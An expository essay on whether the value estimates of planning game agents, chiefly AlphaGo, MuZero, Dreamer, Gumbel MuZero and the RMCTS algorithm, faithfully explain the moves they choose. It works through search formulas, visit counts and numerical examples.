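# Do Learned Value Estimates Explain the Moves of Game Agents That Plan?

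## What is a value estimate, and what would it take for one to explain a move?

A game-playing agent that plans tries out moves inside a model of its game before it makes one for real. Most modern agents of this kind also contain a neural network that scores situations, and they use these scores to estimate how well things should go after each legal move. Researchers and players often read these value estimates as the agent's reasons, saying that it played move A because A had the highest value.

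Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, printed such numbers for one real position. AlphaGo, the Go program that they built at Google DeepMind, had Black in an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, and it was AlphaGo's turn. They gave five statistics for the candidate moves:

- a neural network's estimate of the winning chances right after the move
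- the average of that network's estimates over the continuations that AlphaGo had searched
- the average result of quick games that AlphaGo had played out to the end from those continuations
- the policy prior, which is the probability that a second network, trained on human games, gave to the move before any search
- the share of simulated lines of play that had passed through the move

Each kind of number can be highest for a different move. Any of the top three could be called "the value of the move", but AlphaGo played the move that its search had tried most often. So we need to establish which value the sentence refers to before asking whether the "because" is correct.

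### Return, value and action value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) starts with an agent that interacts with an environment. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. In an Atari game the reward is points, and in Go it is zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities.

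The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return when the agent follows a given policy from there. The action value, Q, is the expected return of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

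$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s. P gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy then takes action a′. The formula is recursive, moving one step ahead each time until the game ends.

In a made-up game of two moves, with γ = 0.9, the agent first chooses between A and B. B earns 3 points at once and 2 points on the next move whatever the agent does, so its action value is 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. A earns nothing at once but leads to a position where the agent can attack for 10 points or retreat for 2. If the agent's policy picks each half the time, A's action value is 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.4. The value gap is 0.6 in favor of A.

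Even with the same rules and position, the value of A depends on how the agent plays its second move. A is worth 9.0 if the agent always attacks on that move, but 1.8 if it always retreats, which makes B much better. Every action value assumes something about how the agent will play afterwards, and a report that omits this assumption is incomplete because changing it can reverse the ranking.

With an opponent in the game, the presupposition covers both sides. Silver and colleagues define the value of a Go position as the expected outcome when one policy plays for both players. Ideally they would have estimated the value under perfect play, but they could only estimate it under their strongest policy network. They had that network play itself, took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained the value network to predict the winner. A value network, or critic, is a learned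 function that estimates a state's value. This one estimates how games end when the policy network plays both colours without search. Neither AlphaGo, which was using search, nor Fan Hui played that way. In the position above, Fan Hui did not give the reply that AlphaGo's search had predicted, though he preferred that reply in his commentary after the game.

### Models, given and learned

An agent needs a way to predict the results of moves if it is to compare them without making them. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) defines a model as reversible access to the workings of the environment. The agent supplies a state and an action, gets back the next state and the reward, and can then go back and try a different action. The rules of chess or Go provide such a model directly. Planning means using the model to simulate actions from the current state and choose one.

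AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor for Go, chess and shogi, was given the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search used the rules: to work out the position after a move, to determine which moves are legal, and to recognise the end of the game. The paper's own agent, MuZero, replaces nearly all of this with a world model, a learned function that predicts what follows an action. MuZero can still check which moves are legal in the actual board position, but deeper in the search it relies only on what the network has learned, and a simulated line of play can continue past the point where the real game would have ended.

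MuZero's world model turns the present situation into a latent state, an internal code, and predicts the next latent state, the reward, the value and the policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues require only that the code make these predictions accurate. The model does not predict boards or screens either, so nobody can look at a predicted position and see what it contains. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) calls the planning process opaque for this reason.

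*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, which also learns its model. Dreamer trains the model to reconstruct what the agent observes, so researchers can turn the model's predictions back into video. It has two other networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that supplies the policy. Both learn from imagined sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates. When Dreamer plays, it samples each action from the actor and does no lookahead.

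*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the model is an active part of the agent's policy, from background planning, in which the model helps to evaluate policies. An agent can do both. MuZero searches before each move and also uses the search results as training targets for its networks. In explaining a move, this distinction matters more than whether the agent was given the rules or learned them, because a value computed during decision-time planning can at least affect the move.

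### Three quantities that share a name

People report at least three different things as "the value of an action".

| Quantity | How one gets it | Later play that it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model value | Predicted reward of the action, plus the discounted estimate of the value network for the predicted next state | That of the player or players whose games the value network learned from |
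| Search value | Average result of the simulations that passed through the action | The continuations that the search tried, and beyond them the value network's player |
| True action value | Expected return in the real game | Whatever policy one states |

In the two-move game, suppose the value network estimates the position after A at 7, although its value under the half-and-half policy is 6. The one-step model value of A is then 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Now suppose the search runs four simulations through A, where a simulation is one pass from the current position to a new one and back. One stops right after A and returns 6.3, two go on to the attack and return 9.0 each, and one tries the retreat and returns 1.8. The search value is the average of these, about 6.5. The true action value is 5.4 if the agent will choose its second move at random, and 9.0 if it will always attack. These values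 for the same move differ by up to 3.6 points, six times the earlier 0.6-point gap between A and B.

AlphaGo's display shows the first two quantities. Go has no rewards before the end and AlphaGo applies no discount, so the one-step model value is the network's estimate for the position after the move. The display shows the search value in two parts, one from the value network and one from the quick games. AlphaGo's search uses a weighted average of the two, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played best with equal weights.

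The true action value is missing because nobody can compute it by exhaustive search in a game with roughly 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. In a small simulator, researchers can estimate the true value of a policy by sampling. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) let the policy play on from a given state in the real environment for a fixed number of steps, then compared the average of the rewards with what MuZero's world model predicted. Such comparisons are necessary because, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out, when a network approximates the value function, its estimates need not converge to the true values.

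### Faithful, accurate, convincing

The explanation "It played A because A had the highest value" claims that the value helped produce the agent's choice. It also suggests that A leads to a higher return in the game than the alternatives. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the choice. Accuracy is the degree to which a value estimate matches the return that would follow in the real game. Whether a person finds the explanation convincing is a separate question.

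Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave an influential account of the distinction between faithful and convincing explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about models that process language. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their clearest example is a system that adds a text generator to a model and trains the generator on explanations written by people. The generator's output will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the model reached its decision. They worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than with no explanation.

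Their two criteria do not include accuracy. A heat map over the words of a sentence is meant to show only which words mattered to the model, so it cannot be wrong about anything outside the model. A value estimate is both a forecast and a component of the agent, and it can fail as either.

Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for testing faithfulness also apply to games. People should not judge faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, since anyone who could see how the model works would not need the explanation. A strong Go player's agreement with AlphaGo's estimates is evidence only that they are plausible. People should not use correct answers to judge faithfulness either, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Even if a stronger program shows that a move was a blunder, the agent may have played it because of its high estimate. If users make better decisions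 with the explanations, that does not show the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

Research on explaining agents uses both sorts of evidence. Cheng and colleagues describe a survey that asked 31 students whether visualisations helped them understand Atari agents, and list it under qualitative evaluation. Under quantitative evaluation, they list experiments that remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how much the agent's performance drops. Only experiments like these, which intervene on the agent or its situation, bear on faithfulness.

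Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that when a model is reputed to be interpretable by design, this remains a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside a language model. Many researchers had read these weights as a record of what the model relied on, until later work cast doubt on that reading. The warning seems especially relevant to value estimates, which are similarly easy to trust because they sit inside the agent and come in units that a player understands. Neither fact shows that they decided the move.

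Faithfulness is also harder to define than it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests lean on three assumptions, and they do not vouch for all of them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model decides alike on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

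Planning agents are a problem for the assumption that two models with the same output must have reached it by the same process. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a trained MuZero on Atari games with a single simulation per move, which leaves the choice to the policy network alone, and it still played well. When this reduced agent makes the same move as the full one, it does so by a different process. An explanation of the move in terms of search values could be right about the full agent but would be wrong about the reduced one.

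Jacovi and Goldberg's main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. An explanation approximates a more complicated process, so it loses information and will differ from the process on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will therefore find one for any method, and will learn little from it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest comparing degrees of faithfulness across models and tasks, and across regions of the input space. Comparing tasks might show that a planning agent's values explain its moves better in Go than in an Atari game. Comparing regions of the input space might show that values explain moves better when search changed the policy network's top choice than when search only confirmed it. Jacovi and Goldberg give no formula for the degree of faithfulness and leave that as a challenge to other researchers.

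This seems the right way to treat value estimates, with one qualification. The agent actually computes its search values, so they need not be approximations of anything inside it. What varies is how much of a choice a search value explains, alongside the policy prior and any other factors.

### A false estimate that decides, and a true one that does not

Suppose the agent in the two-move game has a learned model and plays the action with the higher search value. In training, it almost never attacked in the position after A. Its model predicts 10 points for the attack, but in the real game the attack scores 0. The search value of A is about 6.5, against 4.8 for B, so the agent plays A. The explanation "because A had the highest search value" is faithful to the agent's choice, since the agent would play B if that value were below 4.8. But the explanation is false about the game, because A is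 worth only 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.9 if the agent attacks half the time on its second move.

The case is invented, but real agents have the same weakness. After training MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, He and colleagues found that the learned model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and that it did worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. An agent can still choose good moves when its estimates are wrong. If it overrates A and B by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, and Guei and colleagues report that MuZero's planning makes up for many of its model's errors.

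Dreamer is the opposite case. Suppose its critic is exactly right about every state. An analyst could then compute a correct one-step model value for each action by having the world model predict the result and adding the predicted reward to the critic's discounted estimate. Dreamer doesn't do this calculation when it plays. It samples from the actor, so it sometimes takes an action with a lower value than another, and its action probabilities would be the same if someone deleted the critic after training. The critic did shape those probabilities during training, when Hafner and colleagues make an action more likely if the imagined return after it exceeds the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short. This may explain how the actor learned to favor some actions, but the value an analyst computes for an action is still not a cause of the move.

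## How does MuZero turn value estimates into a move?

Unlike Dreamer, MuZero uses value estimates when it plays. They guide its search throughout, but MuZero then picks its move based on how often the search tried each action, without using the estimates directly. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to trace how the network's value estimates affect the move and what else affects it.

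### Three functions and three losses

MuZero's network has three parts. The representation function h encodes recent observations as a latent state. In Go the observations are the last 8 board positions, and in Atari they are the last 32 screens with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns both a policy and a value, so the two share most of their computation.

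None of these functions outputs an action value, but MuZero can get a one-step model value by applying g to an action and then f to the result. Any better estimate has to come from search.

MuZero trains the three functions together on games that it has already played. It takes a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and applies g five times, each time feeding in the action that the agent really took. At the starting position and after each of the five steps, it compares the network's predictions with what the game and the search produced at that point:

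- The target for the reward is the reward that the agent received. Board games have no rewards before the end, so MuZero omits this loss there.
- The target for the value in board games is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the value that the search estimated ten steps later, all discounted.
- The target for the policy is the set of visit counts from the search at that position, turned into shares that add up to 1.

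Writing u for the observed reward, z for the value target and π for the visit shares, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^{k}) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^{k}) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^{k}) \,\right]$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here r, v and p are the predictions for step k, and each ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its target.

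MuZero's policy prior is hard to separate from its value estimates because of the policy target. The prior is trained to predict how earlier searches distributed their simulations, and value estimates guided those searches. A high prior for an action therefore partly reflects high value estimates in similar positions during training. Those earlier estimates can't be recovered from the prior, which is only a list of probabilities, so an explanation that cites current search values omits their influence.

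Atari scores differ enormously from game to game. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser 2020), a blog post by the first author of the MuZero paper, gives the examples of Pong, where the maximum is 21, and Atlantis, where returns exceed a million. MuZero therefore compresses the targets with a function that grows roughly like a square root, and the network spreads probability over 601 levels from −300 to 300. To get a value in points, the program averages the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and undoes the compression.

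### One simulation

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The simulations build a tree with latent states as nodes and actions as branches. For each action, the tree stores the visit count N(s,a), search value Q(s,a), prior P(s,a), predicted reward and next state.

A simulation starts at the root, which is the current position, and has to choose an action at each node on its way down. It takes the action with the highest score:

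$$\text{score}(s,a) = \overline{Q}(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left[c_1+\log\frac{N(s)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right]$$

N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, and the bar over Q means MuZero has rescaled the search value to lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with a high prior and shrinks as an action's own visit count grows. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Because c₂ is so large, the logarithm adds only about 0.04 even after 800 simulations, so the bracket stays close to 1.25 and is written as c from here on.

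Selection continues until the simulation takes an action that no earlier simulation has taken from that node. MuZero then applies g once to get the reward and the new latent state, and f once to get a policy and a value for that state. It adds the state to the tree as a new node. The policy from f becomes the prior for the new node's actions. The value from f is the simulation's only evaluation of the line of play it followed, because MuZero has no counterpart to AlphaGo's quick games.

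The last stage, called backup, carries the verdict up to the root. For an action that lies m steps above the new node's state, MuZero computes

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_m + \gamma^{m} v$$

where r₁ is the predicted reward of the action itself, the later r's are the predicted rewards further down the line, and v is the value network's estimate at the end. It then updates the running average, replacing Q with (N·Q + G)/(N + 1), and adds 1 to the visit count. When two players alternate, the sign of v changes with the player, because a good position for one is a bad position for the other.

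In Go, chess and shogi there are no intermediate rewards and no discount, so G is v with the right sign. If a chess move has 300 visits, its search value is the average of 300 value network outputs, one for each position the search reached through that move. These positions are predicted by the learned model and may not match the real game. The search selects them by following the moves with the highest scores at the time of each simulation. As simulations accumulate, more of them follow the continuations that look best, so the average moves towards the value of those continuations.

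### Rescaling, and the number for an untried action

The bonus in the selection formula rarely gets far above 1 once an action has a few visits. If MuZero added it to raw Atari returns in the thousands, the prior would have no effect. MuZero therefore takes the smallest and largest values found so far anywhere in the tree and rescales:

$$\overline{Q}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

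The weight of a given value gap therefore depends on the rest of the tree. Suppose two actions have search values of 1,000 and 1,010 points. If the values in the tree run from 990 to 1,010, the rescaled values are 0.50 and 1.00. If the search has also found a line worth 0 points, the rescaled values are 0.99 and 1.00. The gap is 10 points in both trees, but it counts for about fifty times as much in the first, so the gap in points alone doesn't measure how strongly the agent preferred the better action.

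Board games avoid this problem. The program outline that accompanied the paper, which ipsec reproduces in *MuZero pseudocode*, fixes the bounds for these games at −1 and 1 from the start, so a given value gap has the same weight in every search.

An action without visits has no simulations to average, so the formula has to use a default value. The paper sets Q to 0 for every action of a new node but does not specify whether this is 0 before or after rescaling. In a board game, a raw value of 0 is a draw, which becomes 0.5 after rescaling, while a rescaled value of 0 is a certain loss. In the pseudocode, the value part of the score is 0 after rescaling, so MuZero treats an untried action as if its value were the lowest in the tree. The same lines appear in *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which was posted under DeepMind's copyright and outlines a later version of the agent.

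Whether an untried action gets its first simulation therefore depends entirely on its prior. Its score is at most about 36.5 times its prior by the end of an 800-simulation search. If some other action keeps a rescaled value of 0.6 or more throughout, the untried action needs a prior of at least 1.6% to be tried, so an action with a prior of 1% is never tried, however strong it is. If untried actions started with a value of 0.5 instead of 0, the same action would first be tried within a few hundred simulations. During training, MuZero replaces a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise, so the search sometimes tries actions that would otherwise be excluded by the low priors the policy network gives them.

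A move that the search never tried has no search value. If a display shows 0 or the worst value in the tree for that move, the number is a placeholder. It would be false to say that the agent rejected the move because its value was low, since the agent never evaluated it.

### The move comes from the visit counts

When the simulations are over, MuZero has a search value and a visit count for each action at the root. It uses only the counts. The probability of playing action a is

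$$p(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 the agent plays each action in proportion to its visits. As T falls towards 0, the choice concentrates on the action with the most visits. In the pseudocode for board games, T is 1 for the first 30 moves of a game, and after that the agent always plays the most visited move. In Atari, T starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 and then 0.25 as training goes on. (Gumbel MuZero, a later variant, changed this step.)

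Search values affect the move only by steering simulations, so the timing of an intervention matters. If someone overwrites all the search values at the root after the last simulation, MuZero will make the same move, because the function that selects the move never reads them. If they overwrite the values halfway through the search and keep them overwritten, the remaining simulations will take different paths and the move may change.

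The action with the most visits usually has a high search value, because the search visits high-value actions more often. But it may not have the highest value. For example, an action may collect many visits because of its prior, or the search may discover that another action is better when too few simulations remain for that action's visit count to catch up.

The second case can look odd in a display of search statistics. Suppose that after 780 simulations, one action has 15 visits and an average value of 0.40, while the leading action has about 550 visits and a value of 0.60. The search then finds a strong reply deep in the tree below the less-visited action, and the last 20 simulations all go there and return 0.90. That action ends with 35 visits and a search value of about 0.69, the highest at the root, but the agent still plays the move with 550 visits. It would be wrong to say that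 the agent played the move with the highest value, although values guided the search throughout.

### What the visit shares approximate

The selection rule looks as if its designers found it by trial and error, which makes it hard to say how much weight values get overall. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) addresses this by showing that the visit counts approximate the solution of an optimisation problem in which search values and the prior are separate terms.

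Let q be the list of search values at a node, and let |A| be the number of actions. Grill and colleagues define an action's visit share as (1 + N(a)) / (|A| + N), which gives every action one extra visit to avoid dividing by zero. They then ask which policy y, meaning which set of shares adding up to 1, makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$q \cdot y \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{prior},\, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

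The term q·y is the average search value an agent would get by playing according to y. Maximizing this term alone would put the whole share on the action with the highest value. The other term is a penalty for moving away from the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, here the sum of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) over all actions. It is 0 when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches 0 for any action with nonzero prior probability. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to value.

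The solution has a simple form:

$$y(a) = \frac{\lambda \cdot P(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

The constant α is the number, larger than every q, that makes the shares add up to 1. For a fixed α, an action's share is proportional to its prior and rises as the action's value approaches α. In practice, doubling an action's prior doesn't exactly double its share, because α shifts a little to keep the total at 1.

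With c constant, the exploration bonus in MuZero's score equals λ times the prior divided by the action's current visit share. With the visit share as y(a), the score is q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), which is also the slope of the objective in the direction of action a. So each simulation goes to the action whose share, if raised slightly, would improve the objective most. At the optimum, no such improvement is left and all the slopes equal a common value, α. Solving q(a) + λP(a)/y(a) = α for y(a) gives the formula.

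Visits come in whole numbers, so the shares can only approximate the solution. Grill and colleagues prove that if the solution stays fixed during the search, every action's visit share is within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of it after N simulations. With three actions, this bound is 0.04 after 50 simulations and 0.0025 after 800. In a real search the solution moves, because search values change and λ falls, so the bound indicates how quickly the counts can follow but doesn't guarantee how close they get in a particular search.

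They also tested this by building agents that use the exact solution in place of visit counts. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a scaled-down MuZero and only 5 simulations per move, the version with the exact solution scored much better. From about 24 simulations, the two versions had comparable scores. At 50 simulations, using the exact solution only to pick the moves made no noticeable difference to the score. This fits the claim that the formula describes what MuZero does at its usual Atari setting. But equal scores don't show that the two agents make the same moves, so the proof is better evidence.

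### Three actions, with the values fixed

An invented example illustrates the balance between values and prior. Three actions have priors 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rescaled search values 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. In a board game without draws, these values would be winning chances of 50%, 60% and 40%. Action 2 has the highest search value, while the policy network gives action 1 the highest prior. The constant c is 1.25. To isolate the effect of N, the search values stay fixed however many simulations the agent runs, although a real search would change them.

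At N = 50, λ is 1.25 × √50 / 53, or about 0.167. The shares add up to 1 when α is about 0.696. Action 1 gets 0.167 × 0.7 / 0.196, which is about 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.35 for action 2 and 0.06 for action 3. Repeating it for other numbers of simulations gives this table:

| Simulations N | λ | Share of action 1 (prior 0.7, value 0.50) | Share of action 2 (prior 0.2, value 0.60) | Share of action 3 (prior 0.1, value 0.40) |
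|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 163 | 0.096 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The agent prefers action 1 with 50 simulations, although action 2 has the higher search value, but prefers action 2 by a wide margin with 800. MuZero uses 50 simulations for Atari and 800 for board games, so the same priors and values would lead to different moves under the two settings.

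The preference changes when actions 1 and 2 have equal shares, so 0.7/(α − 0.5) = 0.2/(α − 0.6), which gives α = 0.64. The shares then add up to 1 only if λ = 0.096, and λ falls to that level at about 163 simulations.

The visit counts behind the shares at N = 50 are roughly 31, 17 and 2. An agent that plays in proportion to visits (T = 1) would choose action 1 about 62% of the time and action 2 about 34%. At T = 0.25, an agent would choose action 1 about 92% of the time. When MuZero samples its move, the prior and the values determine only the probabilities, and the move is drawn from them at random. Value estimates can therefore help explain why a move was likely, but not why the agent played action 1 on one occasion and action 2 on another from the same counts.

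### Why more simulations weaken the prior

The prior loses influence with more simulations because the exploration bonus shrinks while the rescaled search value stays on the same scale from 0 to 1. If an action keeps a constant share of the visits while the search runs four times as many simulations, the square root in the bonus's numerator doubles and the action's visit count in the denominator quadruples, so the bonus halves. For large N, λ is close to c/√N, and it falls from 0.167 at 50 simulations to 0.044 at 800.

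In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser compares the policy to a human player's first guess after a glance at the board, and says that the policy's influence should diminish as the value estimate becomes more accurate. This design is sensible if more simulations mean better estimates. But the formula uses the number of simulations and includes no measure of accuracy. If the value network misjudges a whole class of positions, 800 simulations will average 800 similar mistakes, and the agent will give that average more weight than an average of 50.

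The same formula also tells us how large a value gap has to be to overrule the prior. When two actions have the same share y, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$q_2 - q_1 = \frac{\lambda\,(P_1 - P_2)}{y}$$

In the example, the agent prefers action 2 only if its value exceeds action 1's by about 0.175 at 50 simulations, or by about 0.045 at 800. If the values are read as winning chances, these thresholds are about 17.5 and 4.5 percentage points. The actual gap is 10 points, which is enough to change the move at 800 simulations but not at 50.

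In the Atari example with 1,000 and 1,010 points, suppose the action worth 1,000 has the higher prior, with priors like those above and 50 simulations. In the tree whose values run from 990 to 1,010, the rescaled gap between the actions is 0.5, which should be more than enough for the search to prefer the action worth 1,010 despite its lower prior. In the tree with the disastrous line, the gap is only 0.01, so the search prefers the action worth 1,000. An irrelevant bad line elsewhere in the tree can therefore reverse the preference between two actions without changing the value of either.

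When all priors are equal, the shares have the same order as the search values, so explaining a move by its value is safest in this case. The explanation is also fairly safe when the agent plays the action with the highest search value even though that action had a lower prior than the other actions, because the prior cannot account for that choice.

Search values are therefore one cause of MuZero's move, along with the prior, the number of simulations and the scale of the tree. Changing a value can change the move. At 800 simulations, lowering the value of action 2 from 0.60 to below about 0.545 makes the agent prefer action 1. At 50 simulations, the agent plays action 1 because the policy network strongly favours it and action 2's value lead of 0.10 is too small to overrule that preference in so short a search, not because action 1 has the highest value. Even then, raising the value of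 action 2 to 0.68 would make the agent play it.

### Using the formula instead of the counts

Visit counts are a slow way to turn search values into a policy. Grill and colleagues point out that when a search finds a promising new line, it may need many more simulations before the counts reflect it, as with the late discovery at simulation 780 above. The formula uses the search values directly, so it would have raised that action's share as soon as the action's average rose.

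In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) built a new search algorithm around this formula. They call its solution the optimized posterior policy. It is "posterior" because it comes after the search, unlike the prior. They use λ = C/√N, which omits the small correction for the number of actions. In the three-action example, the preference then changes at about 170 simulations instead of about 163.

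They also offer a more intuitive reading of the formula, in which the optimized policy is essentially the one that gives all actions the same selection score, α. Ordinary search comes close to this. At N = 50, the counts of 31, 17 and 2 give scores of about 0.693, 0.698 and 0.695 in MuZero's selection formula, so the next simulation would go to action 2. Each visit lowers the score of the action visited, which keeps the scores close together.

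Frankston and Howard use a game with two slot machines to show how long such a search keeps trying a worse action. Each machine pays +1 or −1. One pays +1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, so their average payouts are 0.2 and −0.2. The prior gives both machines equal probability. The search never stops trying the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so halving the share takes four times as many simulations. An agent that plays in proportion to its visits will therefore sometimes make a move with a lower search value, even after a long search.

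Their algorithm, RMCTS, drops the selection rule. At each position in the tree, it uses one simulation for the position itself and divides the rest among the actions according to the prior. It then works back from the end of each line. At every position, it computes the optimized policy from the values below and averages those values, weighted by that policy, to get the position's value.

Frankston and Howard illustrate this with a tiny one-player game. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. The prior gives left and right equal probability at both choices, and the search runs 1,003 simulations with C = 1. At the second choice, the optimized policy goes right with a probability of about 99.6%, so the value of going right at the start is about 1.98. The final policy goes right at the start with a probability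 of about 98.4%. If the algorithm had averaged −3 and 2 according to the prior, going right would have had a value of −0.5, less than the score of 1 for going left, and the agent would have favoured the wrong move. As in the earlier two-move game, the value of the first move depends on the policy assumed for the second.

RMCTS is faster than ordinary search because it can send large batches of positions to the network at once. For a single Othello position and 1,024 simulations, Frankston and Howard measured 8.9 milliseconds for RMCTS and 390 milliseconds for ordinary search. They report that networks trained with RMCTS match the quality of networks trained with ordinary search in about a third of the training time. They tested RMCTS on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello with fairly small networks, and they acknowledge that building the tree from the prior, without adapting it to results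 found during the search, is in itself a disadvantage.

Replacing visit counts with a formula reverses which statistic helps explain the move. In MuZero, the visit counts decide the move, and the search values affect it only through those counts. In RMCTS, the prior determines how many simulations each root action gets before the search computes any values, apart from some random rounding, so the counts provide almost no information about which action looked best. The search values enter the final policy directly. Overwriting them after the last simulation but before RMCTS computes that policy could therefore change its move, whereas overwriting them after MuZero's last simulation would not change MuZero's. The prior is also in the formula, and with the same λ a short search can still favour the action with the lower value.

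## Do other planning agents choose by their value estimates?

MuZero picks its move from visit counts, and RMCTS picks from search values and the prior together. Several other planning agents also compare values at the last step, but often not the values that a display shows. Dreamer and its relatives compute no value during play. A list of action values can look the same in every case, so a reader has to know the agent's selection rule to know what the list explains.

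### Gumbel MuZero adds the prior to the value

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues redesigned MuZero's search to work with few simulations per move (*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, 2022). On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while their Gumbel MuZero learned with 2.

The agent first shortlists m actions, with m at most 16 in Go. For each action, it adds a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution to the policy network's logit, which is the logarithm of the prior plus a constant. It then keeps the m actions with the highest sums. Picking only the highest would be equivalent to sampling one action from the prior, and picking the m highest gives a sample of m different actions.

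A procedure called sequential halving then divides the simulations among the shortlisted actions. With 200 simulations, all 16 actions get about 3 each, the best 8 get about 6 more, the best 4 about 12 more, and the last 2 about 25 more. At each cut, and for the final choice, the agent ranks actions by

$$g(a) + \text{logits}(a) + \left(c_{\text{visit}} + \max_b N(b)\right) c_{\text{scale}}\,\hat{q}(a)$$

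Here q̂(a) is the rescaled search value, c_visit is 50, and c_scale is 1 in board games and 0.1 in Atari. The last two actions have had nearly the same number of simulations, so visit counts can't decide between them. The highest count appears in the formula only as a multiplier on every action's value. Overwriting the search values after the last simulation could therefore change Gumbel MuZero's move, but never MuZero's.

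The three-action example from MuZero shows how much the prior still matters. Action 1 has a prior of 0.7 and a value of 0.50, and action 2 has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.60. Action 1's logit is higher by about 1.25. Suppose the most visited action has 20 visits and the noise is off. With the board-game setting, the value gap of 0.10 is scaled to 70 × 0.10 = 7, which outweighs the logit gap, so the agent chooses action 2. With the Atari setting, the value gap is scaled to only 0.7, so the agent chooses action 1 despite its lower value. Action 2 would need a value lead of about 0.18 to be chosen in Atari, but only about 0.02 in a board game.

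The noise also affects the agent's choice. Danihelka and colleagues set it to zero when they evaluated the agent on Go, but their Atari scores come from training episodes, which include it. With noise in the Atari example, action 1 beats action 2 about 63% of the time. In the first 30 moves of a self-play training game, the agent explores by sampling moves in proportion to their visit counts, as MuZero does.

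Raising c_scale would make the values more decisive. When Danihelka and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything relevant, large settings made the agent play worse. "It chose the action with the highest value" would be a more faithful explanation of that weaker agent's moves. They also prove that the original algorithm chooses at least as well on average as the policy network alone, provided the action values are correct. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) repeats this condition when it adopts the method.

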